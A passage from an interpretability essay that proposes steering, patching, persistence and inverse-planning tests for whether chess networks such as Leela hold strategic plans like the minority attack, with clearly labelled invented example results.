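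A direction found this way is a poor test of the target definition, however, because the method searches for whatever produces the behaviour. If it makes White play e4, we learn only that some change to the activations can do this. Poupart and colleagues caution that an effect on behaviour doesn't establish what a vector means. The direction should instead come from a plan probe trained on positions in which White has not yet committed to either plan. The gradient method can then be a benchmark for how far steering can shift the network's play.

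### The plan-swap test

Nobody has yet steered a chess network from one strategic plan to another. A plan-swap test could do this using, say, 100 Carlsbad positions from different Exchange Variation games, with White to move and still free to choose between the minority attack and the central break. A strong engine should rate the two plans about equally, and the network should favor the minority attack without steering.

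Let $h$ be the activations of all 64 squares after one layer, joined into one long list. Let $w_b$ and $w_e$ be the weights of the probes for b5 and e4. The edit is

$$h' = h + s\,\frac{w_e-w_b}{\lVert w_e-w_b\rVert},$$

with the strength $s$ chosen on separate positions. The researcher applies it every time White is to move. Black's moves come from the unedited network. Each starting position gets 200 rollouts of 20 plies, with moves sampled from the policy.

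If the network uses these representations as targets, Rb1, a4 and b4 should become rarer, f3 should become more common, and e4 should replace b5 as the usual break. White should also play f3 before e4 in positions that require it. The preparatory moves are important evidence because Black may prevent the break.

The test needs three controls:

- **A random direction of equal size.** Many random directions barely affect the policy, so the researcher should also scale some of them up until they change the move probabilities as much as the swap does.
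- **A direction that only favours the move e4.** The policy head gives each move a raw score, or logit, which it then converts into a probability. The researcher averages the gradient of the logit for e4 over positions where the push is legal, and adjusts the strength until e4 occurs about as often as under the swap. This edit should make White push the pawn whether or not the push is prepared.
- **Tactical positions.** These have the same pawn structure, but White has a winning combination that the unedited network finds. The swap should not change the solution. If White overlooks checkmate in order to play f3, the edit affects much more than the plan.

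The next table shows invented results that would support the target definition. Each move's figure is the percentage of rollouts in which it occurs, and the last column is the percentage of tactical positions that the network still solves.

| Edit | Rb1 | a4 | b4 | f3 | b5 | e4 | Tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 41 | 74 | 14 | 62 | 11 | 100 |
| Plan swap | 21 | 12 | 19 | 66 | 13 | 58 | 97 |
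| Random direction | 66 | 40 | 71 | 15 | 59 | 12 | 97 |
| Only the move e4 | 57 | 33 | 60 | 17 | 46 | 60 | 95 |

The plan swap and the single-move direction produce e4 almost equally often, but only the plan swap makes White prepare the move. The random direction changes little, and the plan swap harms tactics no more than the random direction does.

A second set of invented results would count against the definition:

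| Edit | Rb1 | a4 | b4 | f3 | b5 | e4 | Tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 41 | 74 | 14 | 62 | 11 | 100 |
| Plan swap | 62 | 37 | 68 | 17 | 47 | 57 | 96 |
| Random direction | 66 | 40 | 71 | 15 | 59 | 12 | 97 |
| Only the move e4 | 57 | 33 | 60 | 17 | 46 | 60 | 95 |

Here White plays e4 much more often but still prepares b5. The probe's direction works like a preference for one move rather than a target. A single result like this could come from a bad probe or the wrong layer. But if every probe that beat the baselines showed the same pattern at every layer, the target definition would poorly describe how this network chooses between these plans.

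The precision of the results depends on the number of starting positions, not the number of rollouts. Suppose the effect on f3 varies between positions with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. With 100 positions, the standard error of the average effect is 2.5 points. The rise from 14% to 66% would then be unmistakable, but the rise from 14% to 17% could be chance.

### Patching a plan instead of a move

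One advantage of patching over steering is that it copies activations the network itself produced on a real position. To use patching to test for plans, a researcher needs pairs of positions in which a distant change makes one plan pointless but leaves the best immediate moves much the same.

For example, a black knight could be on f8 in position A and on d7 in position B, where it discourages the minority attack. White's best moves in both might be to castle or develop a piece. An engine would have to confirm that b5 is worth preparing only in A, and rollouts would have to show that the network plays for b5 only in A.

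Since the next moves are alike, the patching has to continue over several moves, with new activations to copy each time. The researcher can get these by playing every move in both A and B and, whenever White is to move, replacing the chosen activations in A with those from B. The rollout has to end once a move is illegal in B or Black moves the knight that differs. Rollouts would often last longer for pairs that differ in a pawn.

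The outcome should be a set of moves. One set contains Rb1, a4, b4 and b5, and the other contains f3, Ne2 and e4. Castling belongs to neither because it fits both plans. Let $q_b$ be the share of rollouts in which the first move from either set belongs to the minority attack, and $q_e$ the share in which it belongs to the central break. The measure is

$$L = \ln\frac{q_e}{q_b}.$$

A patch that makes White start with a4 instead of Rb1 leaves $L$ unchanged, as it should. Suppose $q_e$ is 15% and $q_b$ is 75% without a patch, so $L$ is −1.61. If another patch changes them to 60% and 30%, $L$ rises by 2.30 to 0.69.

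A single square may hold too little of the plan for such an effect. Copying all 64 squares is no solution, because the later layers then compute exactly what they would compute for B, and the result is the same as moving the knight on the board. *Distributed alignment search* offers something in between. This method, from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns which directions in the activations carry a particular variable. If the columns of $P$ are these directions, at right angles to each other and of length 1, the patched activations are

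$$h'_A = h_A + PP^{\top}(h_B-h_A).$$

The patch copies only the part of the difference that lies along the learned directions. In the Leela network from the look-ahead studies, the 64 squares have a total of 49,152 activations, so even one direction has 49,152 weights, enough to memorise a few hundred pairs. The researcher can reduce this to 768, at least to start with, by using the same weights on every square. The researcher also chooses the number of directions, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a variant that learns it during training.

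Training on rollouts is awkward because a sampled move has no simple gradient. The researcher could instead train the directions on later positions, where the two plans already require different next moves, then fix them and test them in rollouts from pairs with similar next moves. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the patched network behaves as the hypothesis predicts. Here, the hypothesis predicts that White's first plan move will belong to the plan for B.

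A high score could mean only that the learned directions encode the black knight's location. To rule this out, the researcher should test them on pairs in which something else decides the plan, such as a white bishop on h4, which Semkov says favours the central break. If directions learned from knight pairs also switch the plan in bishop pairs, they encode something the two situations share, and the plan is the most natural explanation.

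### Edits that succeed for the wrong reason

Patching a learned direction can change the output more than copying the whole state that contains it. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared distributed alignment search with copying the whole state. In one language model's judgements of film reviews, a single learned direction changed the output three times as much as the whole state did. They also proved that the effects of separate parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. So if moving the knight on the board raises $L$ by 2.9 but patching a learned direction raises it by 4.0, the remaining activations must lower $L$ by about 1.1.

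According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, most of the excess comes from training the search to make the effect as large as possible. When they trained it to match the effect of the complete input change instead, most of the excess disappeared. The excess is therefore weak evidence that the direction isolates the plan better than the full activations do. A search for plan directions should also aim to match the effect of the complete input change, which is 2.9 here.

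Patching can also mislead by activating a pathway that the network never normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how this can happen with a learned direction. One activation may vary with the plan but have no influence on later layers, while another never varies but would strongly influence them if it did. Patching along a direction that combines the two can use differences in the first activation to change the second, which changes the plan through a mechanism that is inactive in ordinary play. To check for this, the researcher removes the part of the direction that later layers ignore and patches again. If the effect disappears, the original result depended on the unused pathway and was misleading.

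*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that common interventions often create activations unlike any the network normally produces, and that some of these are harmless because the unusual part doesn't affect what later layers compute. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how to recognise the harmful cases. They planted hidden pathways in language models that stayed inactive on all their test prompts. When these pathways were easy to detect in single neurons, between 81% and 100% of the successes of distributed alignment search on a task that required the right pronoun depended mainly on them.

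On the pronoun task, two common measures of how far edited activations are from normal ones did worse than chance at picking out the successes that relied on a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen got better results by restricting each neuron in later layers to the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measuring how much of the effect was lost. This test worked well when individual neurons left their normal range, but was unreliable when only their combination was unusual.

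In chess, the ranges could be measured on unedited positions in which White plays for e4. If White still switches to the central break under these restrictions, a hidden pathway is less likely to be responsible. It is unclear how common such pathways are when researchers haven't planted them. In ordinary GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found almost no successes that relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes on one grammar task did, after Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions most likely to carry the real signal.

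### Edits that fail for the wrong reason

An edit can also fail to change the network's play even when the network uses the target. Suppose the researcher removes the representation of b5 after layer 8 and White still plays the minority attack. The activations still contain the positions of the pawns and rooks, so a later layer may recompute the plan from them. The researcher can check by running the b5 probe after each later layer. If the probe's readout recovers by layer 12, the researcher has to repeat the edit in several layers before concluding that b5 plays no role.

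Other components may also take over without restoring the representation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer's effect increased and partly made up for the loss. Removing a component may then have much less effect than its normal role would suggest, as *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) points out. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) finds that the apparent repair depends on the strength of the edit, so a test for a plan should use several strengths.

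*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a way to find the backups by removing the main components and looking for others that become important only then. In a small language model completing a sentence with the right name, the researchers held the backups at the outputs they had before the removal. Performance fell, so the backups had been offsetting part of the damage from the removal.

In a chess version, the researcher would remove the b5 direction and look for attention heads that now contribute more to Rb1, a4 and b4, then hold those heads at their values from the unedited run. If White's preference for the minority attack falls sharply only after this second step, the first step gave a false negative. Holding some heads fixed while the rest of the network changes can produce activations that never occur in normal play, so this result also needs the check on later neurons.

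## A plan as a representation that stays stable across moves

If a researcher steers a network towards e4 on every turn, the researcher maintains the aim. To have a plan under the stability definition, the network has to maintain the same aim by itself until there is a reason to change it.

### Intentions that resist reconsideration

This idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who treated intentions as parts of plans in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) and *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992). Bratman asks why people form intentions about the future instead of deciding when the time comes. One reason is that deliberation takes time and effort, so it helps to settle some questions in advance. The other is that intentions help people coordinate their own actions and those of others. Someone who has decided to fly home on Sunday can arrange a ride to the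 airport, and a spouse can plan to meet the plane. These benefits would disappear if the traveller kept reconsidering the decision, so Bratman calls resistance to reconsideration "a defining feature of intention".

New information can still overturn an intention. If you have decided to go to the theatre and then learn that you can't get there, you have to reconsider, whereas one more reason to go changes nothing. An intermediate case is finding out on arrival that a string quartet is playing nearby. A fresh comparison might favour the quartet, but by too little to be worth the trouble of making it. Bratman argues that it can then be reasonable to see the play because you had already decided to, even though someone choosing from scratch would reasonably have picked the concert.

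In *Intention beyond desire*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found this kind of commitment in a simple game. Fifty students moved a figure across a grid to either of two equally distant restaurants, in as few steps as possible. In the last round, as soon as a step revealed which restaurant a student was heading for, the program pushed the figure back so that the other restaurant was closer. Of the 50 students, 35 still went to the original restaurant. A simulated agent that chose each step from its present position alone never did so in 50 runs. In earlier rounds, random pushes sometimes left the two restaurants equally far away. The students then kept their original goal in 30 of 41 cases, compared with 26 of 52, or chance level, for the simulated agent.

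Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, define commitment by the conditions under which an agent may give up a goal. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) makes this measurable by defining an agent as committed to a goal if a score for its intention stays high from some point on and falls substantially only when the agent has reached the goal or can no longer reach it. This definition is too strict for chess, where a good player also gives up a plan to push a pawn to b5 when the push is still possible but no longer achieves anything.

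### A network that decides afresh on every turn

A memoryless network cannot be committed to a plan in Bratman's sense, because its activations are identical whenever the same position arises. White may have put a rook on b1 to prepare b5 in one game and as a waiting move in another, but once the two games reach the same position, the network represents the same aim in both or in neither. An earlier decision can affect the present one only through its effect on the position. The fine-tuned Leela of Jenner and colleagues is memoryless, and so is the simulated agent in the restaurant game.

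It isn't clear that such a network would gain anything from committing to a plan. It performs the same computation on every turn, so keeping an old aim would save no effort. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a mathematical model of agents whose plans break down. In this model, changing a plan has a downside because other people or agents may rely on it. If making a new plan takes no effort, this reliance is the only reason left to keep a worse one. That reason doesn't apply to a network playing White, because it has no partner who relies on the minority attack.

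One response is that a memoryless network has no plans in Bratman's sense. At best it has a judgement of what is desirable given what it now knows. The philosopher Donald Davidson, whom Bratman quotes, compared such a judgement to an interim report. It may stay the same for a long time, but only because the reasons for it do. Bratman thinks this account leaves out the stability that makes intentions useful.

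The other response is that a plan counts as stable if the network keeps deriving the same aim. In Karpov's game, the pawn structure that made b5 attractive on move 20 was still there on move 26. A network that derives the aim of b5 each turn, chooses its moves accordingly and drops the aim when Black refutes it would play like one that had stored it. Anyone who wants to predict or change the play could treat the two networks alike.

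The second response is more useful for chess, but it makes the definition much easier to satisfy. If the network only recomputes its aim at each move, the aim may persist because the board hardly changes. A measurement of stability has to distinguish this from persistence due to a plan.

### Measuring persistence

Let $r_t$ be the plan readout for b5 on White's turn $t$, and let $s_t$ be the score from a model that has the same training labels but sees only the board. The persistence of the plan over $k$ of White's turns is

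$$P(k) = \operatorname{corr}(r_t, r_{t+k}) - \operatorname{corr}(s_t, s_{t+k}).$$

A correlation of 1 means that turns with high scores are reliably followed, $k$ turns later, by high scores, and a correlation of 0 means that the two scores have no linear relation. Here is an invented series of ten turns in which White settles on b5 around the fourth:

| White's turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
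|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan readout | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Board-only score | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

For $k = 1$ there are nine pairs of neighbouring turns, starting with (0.2, 0.3), (0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7). Their correlation is 0.72 for the plan readout and 0.22 for the board-only score, so $P(1)$ is 0.50. For $k = 2$ there are eight pairs, the correlations are 0.52 and 0.32, and $P(2)$ is 0.20.

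One game is far too little data for a test, and a correlation computed from it can miss a stable plan. A readout of 0.8 on all ten turns would be stable, but its correlation would be undefined because nothing varies. The researcher therefore has to pool pairs from hundreds of games, some heading for b5 and some for e4. For a plan like Karpov's, $k$ should go up to 7.

Pooling games makes the raw correlation between a probe's scores on different turns almost useless by itself. Suppose a probe detects only the Carlsbad structure, giving 0.45 when it is present and 0.03 otherwise. Pawns move so little that most games keep the same score for many turns, so the correlation is close to 1. A readout for a king attack could also persist just because the black king stays where it castled.

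Subtracting the board-only correlation helps, but it can also penalise a good readout. If Black refutes the attack, the plan readout should fall, while a crude board-only score may stay high because the pawns are still in place. The correlations might then be 0.90 for the plan readout and 0.95 for the board-only score, which gives the plan readout a negative $P(k)$ even though it is the better measure. The researcher can avoid this by using only pairs of turns between which a strong engine's evaluation of b5 stays the same.

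A second comparison is possible, modelled on work with language models. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how long the signal of a learned feature lasts after the feature becomes active. Let $p_t$ be the strength of the signal at token $t$ and $\bar p$ its average over all tokens. The persistence after $\tau$ tokens is

$$R(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_{t+\tau}\mid \text{active at } t]-\bar p}{\mathbb{E}[p_t\mid \text{active at } t]-\bar p}.$$

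The measure is 1 if the signal keeps its full strength and 0 if it has returned to its average. As a control, Luo and colleagues joined sentences from different documents, which keeps each sentence intact but breaks the continuity of the whole text. The signals faded faster in these shuffled texts, so part of their persistence depended on the larger context.

The chess counterpart would pair $r_t$ with a readout from another game that has the same pawns $k$ turns later. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the correlation is 0.80 within the same game and 0.65 across such games. The pawn structure then accounts for most of the persistence, and the remaining 0.15 must come from something else that lasts within a game. That could be a rook that stays on b1 rather than a plan, so the board-only model is still needed alongside this control.

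A positive $P(k)$ means only that the network has made a lasting aim easier to read from its activations than from the board. Neither comparison can reveal a commitment stored only in the network, because a memoryless network's activations contain no information that the board lacks.

### Neutral moves and refutations

Persistence over whole games mixes turns on which the plan should survive with turns on which it shouldn't. Two proposed tests separate them.

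In the first, the position changes but the reasons to play b5 do not. For example, White might play h3 and Black might move the king to h8. An engine has to confirm that the advantage of b5 over White's other plans is the same before and after. The readout should barely change, even when several neutral moves in a row have changed more squares than a typical preparatory move does. If it changes sharply whenever a piece moves, it is responding to the arrangement of the pieces rather than the plan.

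A constant output would pass that test, so the second test requires the readout to fall when Black refutes the plan. For instance, Black might bring a knight to b6, after which b5 no longer benefits White according to engine analysis. Suppose the readout typically changes by 0.04 on neutral turns and falls from 0.80 to 0.25 after the refutation (again invented numbers). The fall is nearly fourteen times the usual change. If a memoryless network detects the refutation at all, the fall has to come on White's next turn. If the readout declines only over the next four or five turns, the probe may be responding to visible consequences, such as White's pieces leaving the queenside.

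Bratman's distinctions suggest including milder setbacks too. Black could make b5 slightly worse than e4 without making it pointless. A committed player might carry on with b5, like the theatre-goer who ignores the quartet. Tewari calls this commitment hysteresis, meaning that an agent keeps executing a plan it would never choose if it were starting fresh. A memoryless network starts fresh every time, so it can't show hysteresis between two games that have reached the same board, though a network that also takes earlier positions as input can.

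### The same board with a different past

Informal evidence shows that a game's history can have a large effect on such networks' output. Cooke (2018), in the forum thread *How Leela uses history planes*, gave an early Leela network a position in which Black could win White's queen by pinning it with a bishop on b4. Black's knight had just moved to c6, where it protected b4. The network gave the bishop move a probability of 19.3% with the game's history and 0.31% without it. When Black had protected b4 with a pawn move instead, the figures were 18.4% and 0.74%. After a knight move that did not protect b4, the probability was tiny with or without the history. Cooke concluded that the network uses recent moves to identify squares that have just gained protection.

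That is a tactical use of history. The comparison is also flawed because, as another forum member pointed out, the network always had history during training, so blank history is unfamiliar input and may simply make it play worse. A history-swap test avoids this problem by comparing two real histories that end in the same position.

For example, in one game White could play Ne2, f3 and Bf2, which suit the central break, and then Rb1, a3 and b4, which suit the minority attack. In the other game, White would play the minority-attack moves first. If Black makes the same moves in both games, the final boards are identical. Black's last move should be a one-square pawn move, so that the fifty-move count and en passant rights also match. If a network's input includes the seven previous positions, it shows White's last three moves, which belong to the minority attack in the first game and the central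 break in the second.

The researcher then compares the b5 readouts from the two versions. A memoryless network must give exactly the same value for both, so the comparison also checks the code. If a network with history input gives a higher value after Rb1, a3 and b4, past play has shifted the readout. Rollouts from both versions can show whether past play also shifts the network's moves. The effect may fade as new positions push the old ones out of the input.

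Such a shift may not reflect commitment to a plan, because earlier moves are also evidence about the position. David Wu, who wrote the Go program KataGo, gives an example quoted in Hoffmann's forum thread *Trying to understand AlphaZero and LC0* (2025). A hallway has a lever at each end, one good and one bad. The network cannot tell them apart, but a tree search can. If the search stepped left on the previous turn, the left lever is probably the good one, so a network trained on the search's moves learns to keep going left. KataGo's configuration file *gtp example* has a setting that is meant to limit how much earlier moves influence the program's predictions when those moves may have been bad.

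This habit could make a network look committed to a plan when it plays without search. Its first step to the left would be a guess, but on the next turn the network would treat that guess as the result of a search and continue left.

Adding a refutation to the history-swap test can help show whether the network treats earlier moves as evidence or is committed to a plan. Suppose Black's last move, the same in both games, makes b5 pointless in a way White could not have foreseen earlier. White's preparation for b5 is then poor evidence that b5 is still good, so the two readouts should be nearly equal. If the readout remains clearly higher after the minority-attack history, the network has kept an aim that the current board no longer supports. This would resemble what Bratman calls resistance to reconsideration, although the network could also have learned to give past moves too much weight.

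### Steering on one turn only

A different test shows how a plan can last in a network that keeps no memory between moves. The researcher edits the network to steer it towards e4 on a single turn, then lets it play normally. After that turn, only the move that the edit produced remains, so if White keeps preparing e4, the changed board must be the reason.

This follows from a simple equation. Let $\pi'(m)$ be the probability of move $m$ on the edited turn, and let $q(m)$ be the share of ordinary, unedited rollouts that lead to e4 after that move. The share of rollouts that lead to e4 after a single edit is

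$$Q' = \sum_m \pi'(m)\,q(m).$$

In the next table, all numbers are invented and White has only three moves to consider:

| Move | Probability without edit | Probability with edit | Later e4, given this move |
|---|---|---|---|
| f3 | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Rb1 | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Castling | 40% | 30% | 15% |

The move e4 follows in 14.5% of rollouts without the edit (6 + 2.5 + 6) and in 41% with it (36 + 0.5 + 4.5). The whole increase comes from White choosing a different first move, mostly f3. Playing f3 by hand without editing the activations would lead to the same later play as an edit that produces f3. If the researcher measures a rate clearly different from 41%, the code probably has a mistake, such as an edit that stayed switched on.

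The equation can fail for the recurrent Sokoban network, because that network carries its edited activations into the next step. It holds for chess networks with history input, since they also receive only the record of the game. But in these networks, the pawn's move to f3 affects later turns through both the history and the board, and separating the two effects requires a history swap.

Bratman calls this way of sustaining a plan a snowball effect, in which acting on an intention changes the world so that it makes more sense to continue. *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning* (Makowski, 2016) lists it as one of three sources of stability in Bratman's later work, along with the effort of reconsidering and the habit of not doing so. A memoryless network has neither of the other two, but it can still benefit from the snowball effect, because each preparatory move brings its goal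 closer and may make a rival plan harder.

The single-turn test can measure how strong this effect is. In the example, the chance of a later e4 rises from 14.5% to 60% once the pawn is on f3. An engine can check whether the position justifies the increase. If b5 is still as good as e4 after f3, the network may favour e4 mainly because f3 and e4 often occurred together in its training games. The network would then be using the pawn on f3 much as Wu's network uses the previous step in the hallway.

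### Readouts that blink or drift

All these tests need a probe whose output means the same thing on every turn, but the network's input format makes this difficult. Poupart describes a "blinking problem" in learned chess features. Because the program flips the board for Black, the same feature can have one meaning on White's turns and another on Black's. A probe for White's push to b5 would then read the wrong square after every White move. Its readout might alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 even though White's plan never changed, giving a correlation of −1 between readouts one ply apart and +1 between readouts two plies apart.

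The measure $P(k)$ avoids this by comparing only White's turns. Readings on Black's turns require a second probe, trained on positions with Black to move. That probe reads something slightly different, the network's representation of an opponent's plan.

A probe's readout can also drift as pieces leave the board. If its training positions mostly had 28 pieces, it may give lower scores in positions with 20, whatever the plan. Suppose its average readout is 0.50 with 28 pieces and 0.38 with 20, in test positions where b5 is equally likely at both counts. A fall from 0.80 to 0.68 during a series of exchanges is then no evidence that White's aim has changed. The researcher can subtract the average readout for each piece count, or train on positions with many different piece counts. Drift can also inflate $P(k)$, because a slow decline makes neighbouring readouts similar.

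Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a small number of active features, have a related weakness. They normally process each input separately, so a feature may switch on and off even when the activations change smoothly. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured this with the image model DINOv2. The correlation between consecutive video frames was 0.435 for the model's activations but only 0.277 for the autoencoder's features. A feature for a hand pushing an object could vanish for a frame or two and then return. Training the features to be consistent over time raised the correlation only to 0.299. If a plan feature in a chess network switches on and off, the researcher should check the original activations before concluding that the network's plan keeps changing.

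Other autoencoders build consistency in more directly. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one group of features to have similar values on neighbouring tokens and different values in unrelated texts. When they joined passages from Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and the *Bhagavad Gita*, these features changed smoothly with the subject, while those of an ordinary autoencoder varied almost from token to token. Luo and colleagues let each feature learn its own timescale. If $a_t$ is the feature's new activation and $\lambda$ its learned persistence, the stored value is

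$$z_t = \lambda z_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)a_t.$$

Most features learned short timescales. The slowest 1% carried information about context, and a probe on the slowest features identified the current subject of a text almost as well as a probe on features chosen using subject labels.

These methods could help find candidate plans in chess, but they also make features more persistent, so persistence becomes weaker evidence of a plan. In the formula above, the autoencoder carries old values forward. With $\lambda = 0.9$, 59% of an old value would remain five turns after Black had refuted the plan, even if the chess network had dropped it at once. The tests should therefore use $a_t$, which depends only on the present activations. The features of Bhalla and colleagues have no such memory, but they are trained to change slowly, so the training may explain why one stays steady through neutral moves.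 A sharp fall when Black refutes b5 would be better evidence, because the training discourages sudden changes.

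## A plan as a sequence of moves that serves one aim

Most of Karpov's moves between b4 and b5 did not prepare the push directly. Under the sequence definition, the whole series is still a plan if one shared aim explains it better than separate reasons do. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the journal version of the study by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, gives a similar working definition of a plan: "a deliberate sequence of actions optimizing for one or more relevant concepts". Here "deliberate" means that the sequence has an underlying reason. That reason has to be an intermediate goal that suits the position, such as capturing a particular piece or controlling more of the board, because the goal of winning is the same in every position.

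A researcher can try to infer this reason from the moves, or look for it in the activations.

### Inferring an aim from moves

People constantly infer aims from actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, give the example of a woman who stops in the street, turns and runs back the way she came. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have just finished an errand. Their model of such inferences runs planning in reverse. It assumes that people usually choose efficient means to their goals, calculates how probable the observed actions would be under each goal, and then applies Bayes' rule. For White's moves in a chess game, the rule is

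$$P(G\mid m_1,\dots,m_n)\ \propto\ P(G)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(m_i\mid x_i,G).$$

$P(G)$ is the prior, the probability of aim $G$ before White makes any of the moves. Each of the other factors is the probability that a player with this aim would choose move $m_i$ in position $x_i$. The sign $\propto$ means that the results for all aims still have to be rescaled to add up to 1.

Take a position from the Exchange Variation in which White castles, then plays Rb1 and then b4. All numbers in the table are invented.

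| Aim | Prior | Castling | Rb1 | b4 | Product | Probability of the aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority attack | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.024 | 97.6% |
| Central break | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.000525 | 2.1% |
| King attack | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.000075 | 0.3% |

After castling, the minority attack has a probability of only 46%, because castling suits the central break just as well. Rb1 raises this to 80%, and b4 raises it to 98%. The calculation uses only how well each move suits the aim in the position where White played it, so the moves don't have to come in a fixed order or on fixed turns.

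Baker and colleagues obtain the probabilities of the actions from a simulated agent that pays a cost for every step until it reaches its goal. The agent prefers cheap routes but sometimes errs. A common way to write this is

$$P(m\mid x,G)=\frac{e^{\beta Q_G(x,m)}}{\sum_{m'}e^{\beta Q_G(x,m')}},$$

where $Q_G(x,m)$ measures how well move $m$ serves the aim and $\beta$ how reliably the agent picks the best move. Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner showed around 2010 that an ordinary planning program can do the same job. For each possible goal, the program finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions and the cheapest plan that does not. If the observed actions would be a costly detour on the way to a goal, that goal is improbable.

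In chess there is no optimal plan for White alone, since Black moves too. The researcher could instead get $Q_G$ from a search that rewards White for reaching b5 and penalises moves that lower White's winning chances. Counting how often each move occurred in games where b5 followed doesn't work, though it would be easier. If both players choose their moves from the present position alone, and the researcher uses such counts for both sides, the earlier moves cancel out. The formula then gives only the rate at which b5 follows from the current position, which is a forecast and not evidence of an aim.

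Players also change their minds, as Botvinnik did when he put a rook on b1 and then played in the centre. Baker and colleagues tested versions of their model in which the goal can change along the way or include subgoals. In three experiments, people watched animated figures move through simple mazes and judged where the figures were heading. The results supported the view that people infer goals roughly as the model describes.

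### Separate choices can look like a plan

The table compares three aims but leaves out the possibility that White has none of them and simply picks a good move each time. White might put the rook on b1 because the square is safe and useful, play b4 because it gains space, and play b5 because it attacks c6. Each move creates the reason for the next, so the sequence looks orderly even though White did not have b5 in mind at the start.

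Suppose this player, who chooses each move separately, would choose castling, Rb1 and b4 with probabilities of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.35. The product is 0.0315, compared with 0.06 for the minority attack and 0.0015 for the central break (leaving out the priors). The moves are then 40 times as probable under the minority attack as under the central break, but only 1.9 times as probable as under separate choices. If White has one of these two aims, the moves are strong evidence that it is the minority attack, but they are only weak evidence that White has an aim at all.

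Collecting more games doesn't solve the problem, because the most accurate model of a network's separate choices is its own policy. If the network samples its moves from that policy, no model based on aims can predict them better on average. An aim can still be the better explanation because it can explain many choices at once. It does so if a researcher who knows only that White wants to play b5 can predict from this how White will respond to an unfamiliar change in the position.

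This also makes the definition usable for a network that has no memory between moves. The open question is whether the same aim influences the network's choice on every turn or each move has unrelated reasons.

### Changing the game to test for an aim

Three changes to the game can help answer this question. All three are proposals, and the numbers are invented.

**Blocking the usual route.** By the age of six months, infants treat simple actions as aimed at a goal, and in studies that Baker and colleagues review, infants expected someone to take the most efficient new route when the surroundings changed. Children also find new routes themselves. *A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning* describes an experiment in which adults pulled a barbell-shaped object apart with their hands. Children given a version too big to grip held one end with both hands and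 clamped the other between their knees. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, an earlier paper on the same model, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe used an inferred goal to predict how an agent will act when its constraints change.

In the Carlsbad structure, White often supports the advance to b4 with a rook on b1. A black bishop on f5 can make b1 unsafe for the rook. White can then support b4 with a pawn on a3, or offer to trade off the bishop on d3 first. A network that had only learned that b4 follows Rb1 should now play b4 and b5 much less often, while one that is aiming for b5 should use one of these alternatives. For example, a3 might rise from 12% to 55% of rollouts, while b5 falls only from 62% to 54%.

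A strong player who chooses each move separately will also find a3 if it is the best move, so the test should use positions in which an engine rates a3 no higher than a useful move unrelated to b5, such as h3. The test should also include several kinds of obstacle, because the aim of playing b5 predicts the right detour around each one, whereas explaining the detours as separate choices requires a different reason each time.

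A researcher can also test for a plan by offering White a small gain that requires abandoning its aim. For example, Black could leave a pawn that White can win only by sending a rook to the other side of the board for several moves. The researcher varies how much the capture is worth and finds the point at which White accepts half the time. A player who cares only about the value of each move should accept as soon as the capture is better than continuing. If White accepts at an advantage of 0.01 in ordinary positions but needs 0.06 during a minority attack, it is giving up about 0.05 in value to keep its aim. If the two thresholds are equal, the result is inconclusive, because a good player with a plan should still abandon it for something better.

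Accepting the pawn may not reflect a change of aim either. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid to a goal square. When a key opened a door on the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its inefficient steps were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A chess network might likewise take a loose pawn because captures are usually good, so the ordinary positions used for comparison must offer the same kind of capture.

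A researcher can test for a plan by varying the opponent's replies. From one position, the researcher has Black make each of six sensible replies that leave b5 worth playing, then lets the network continue. If White needs a different next move after four of the replies but still reaches b5 in 58% to 66% of the rollouts after every one, the goal varies less than the moves used to reach it. If White makes the same three moves whatever Black does and reaches b5 only when those moves fit, the sequence looks like a habit. The researcher should also try a seventh reply that refutes b5, because a player with an aim should notice that b5 no longer works.

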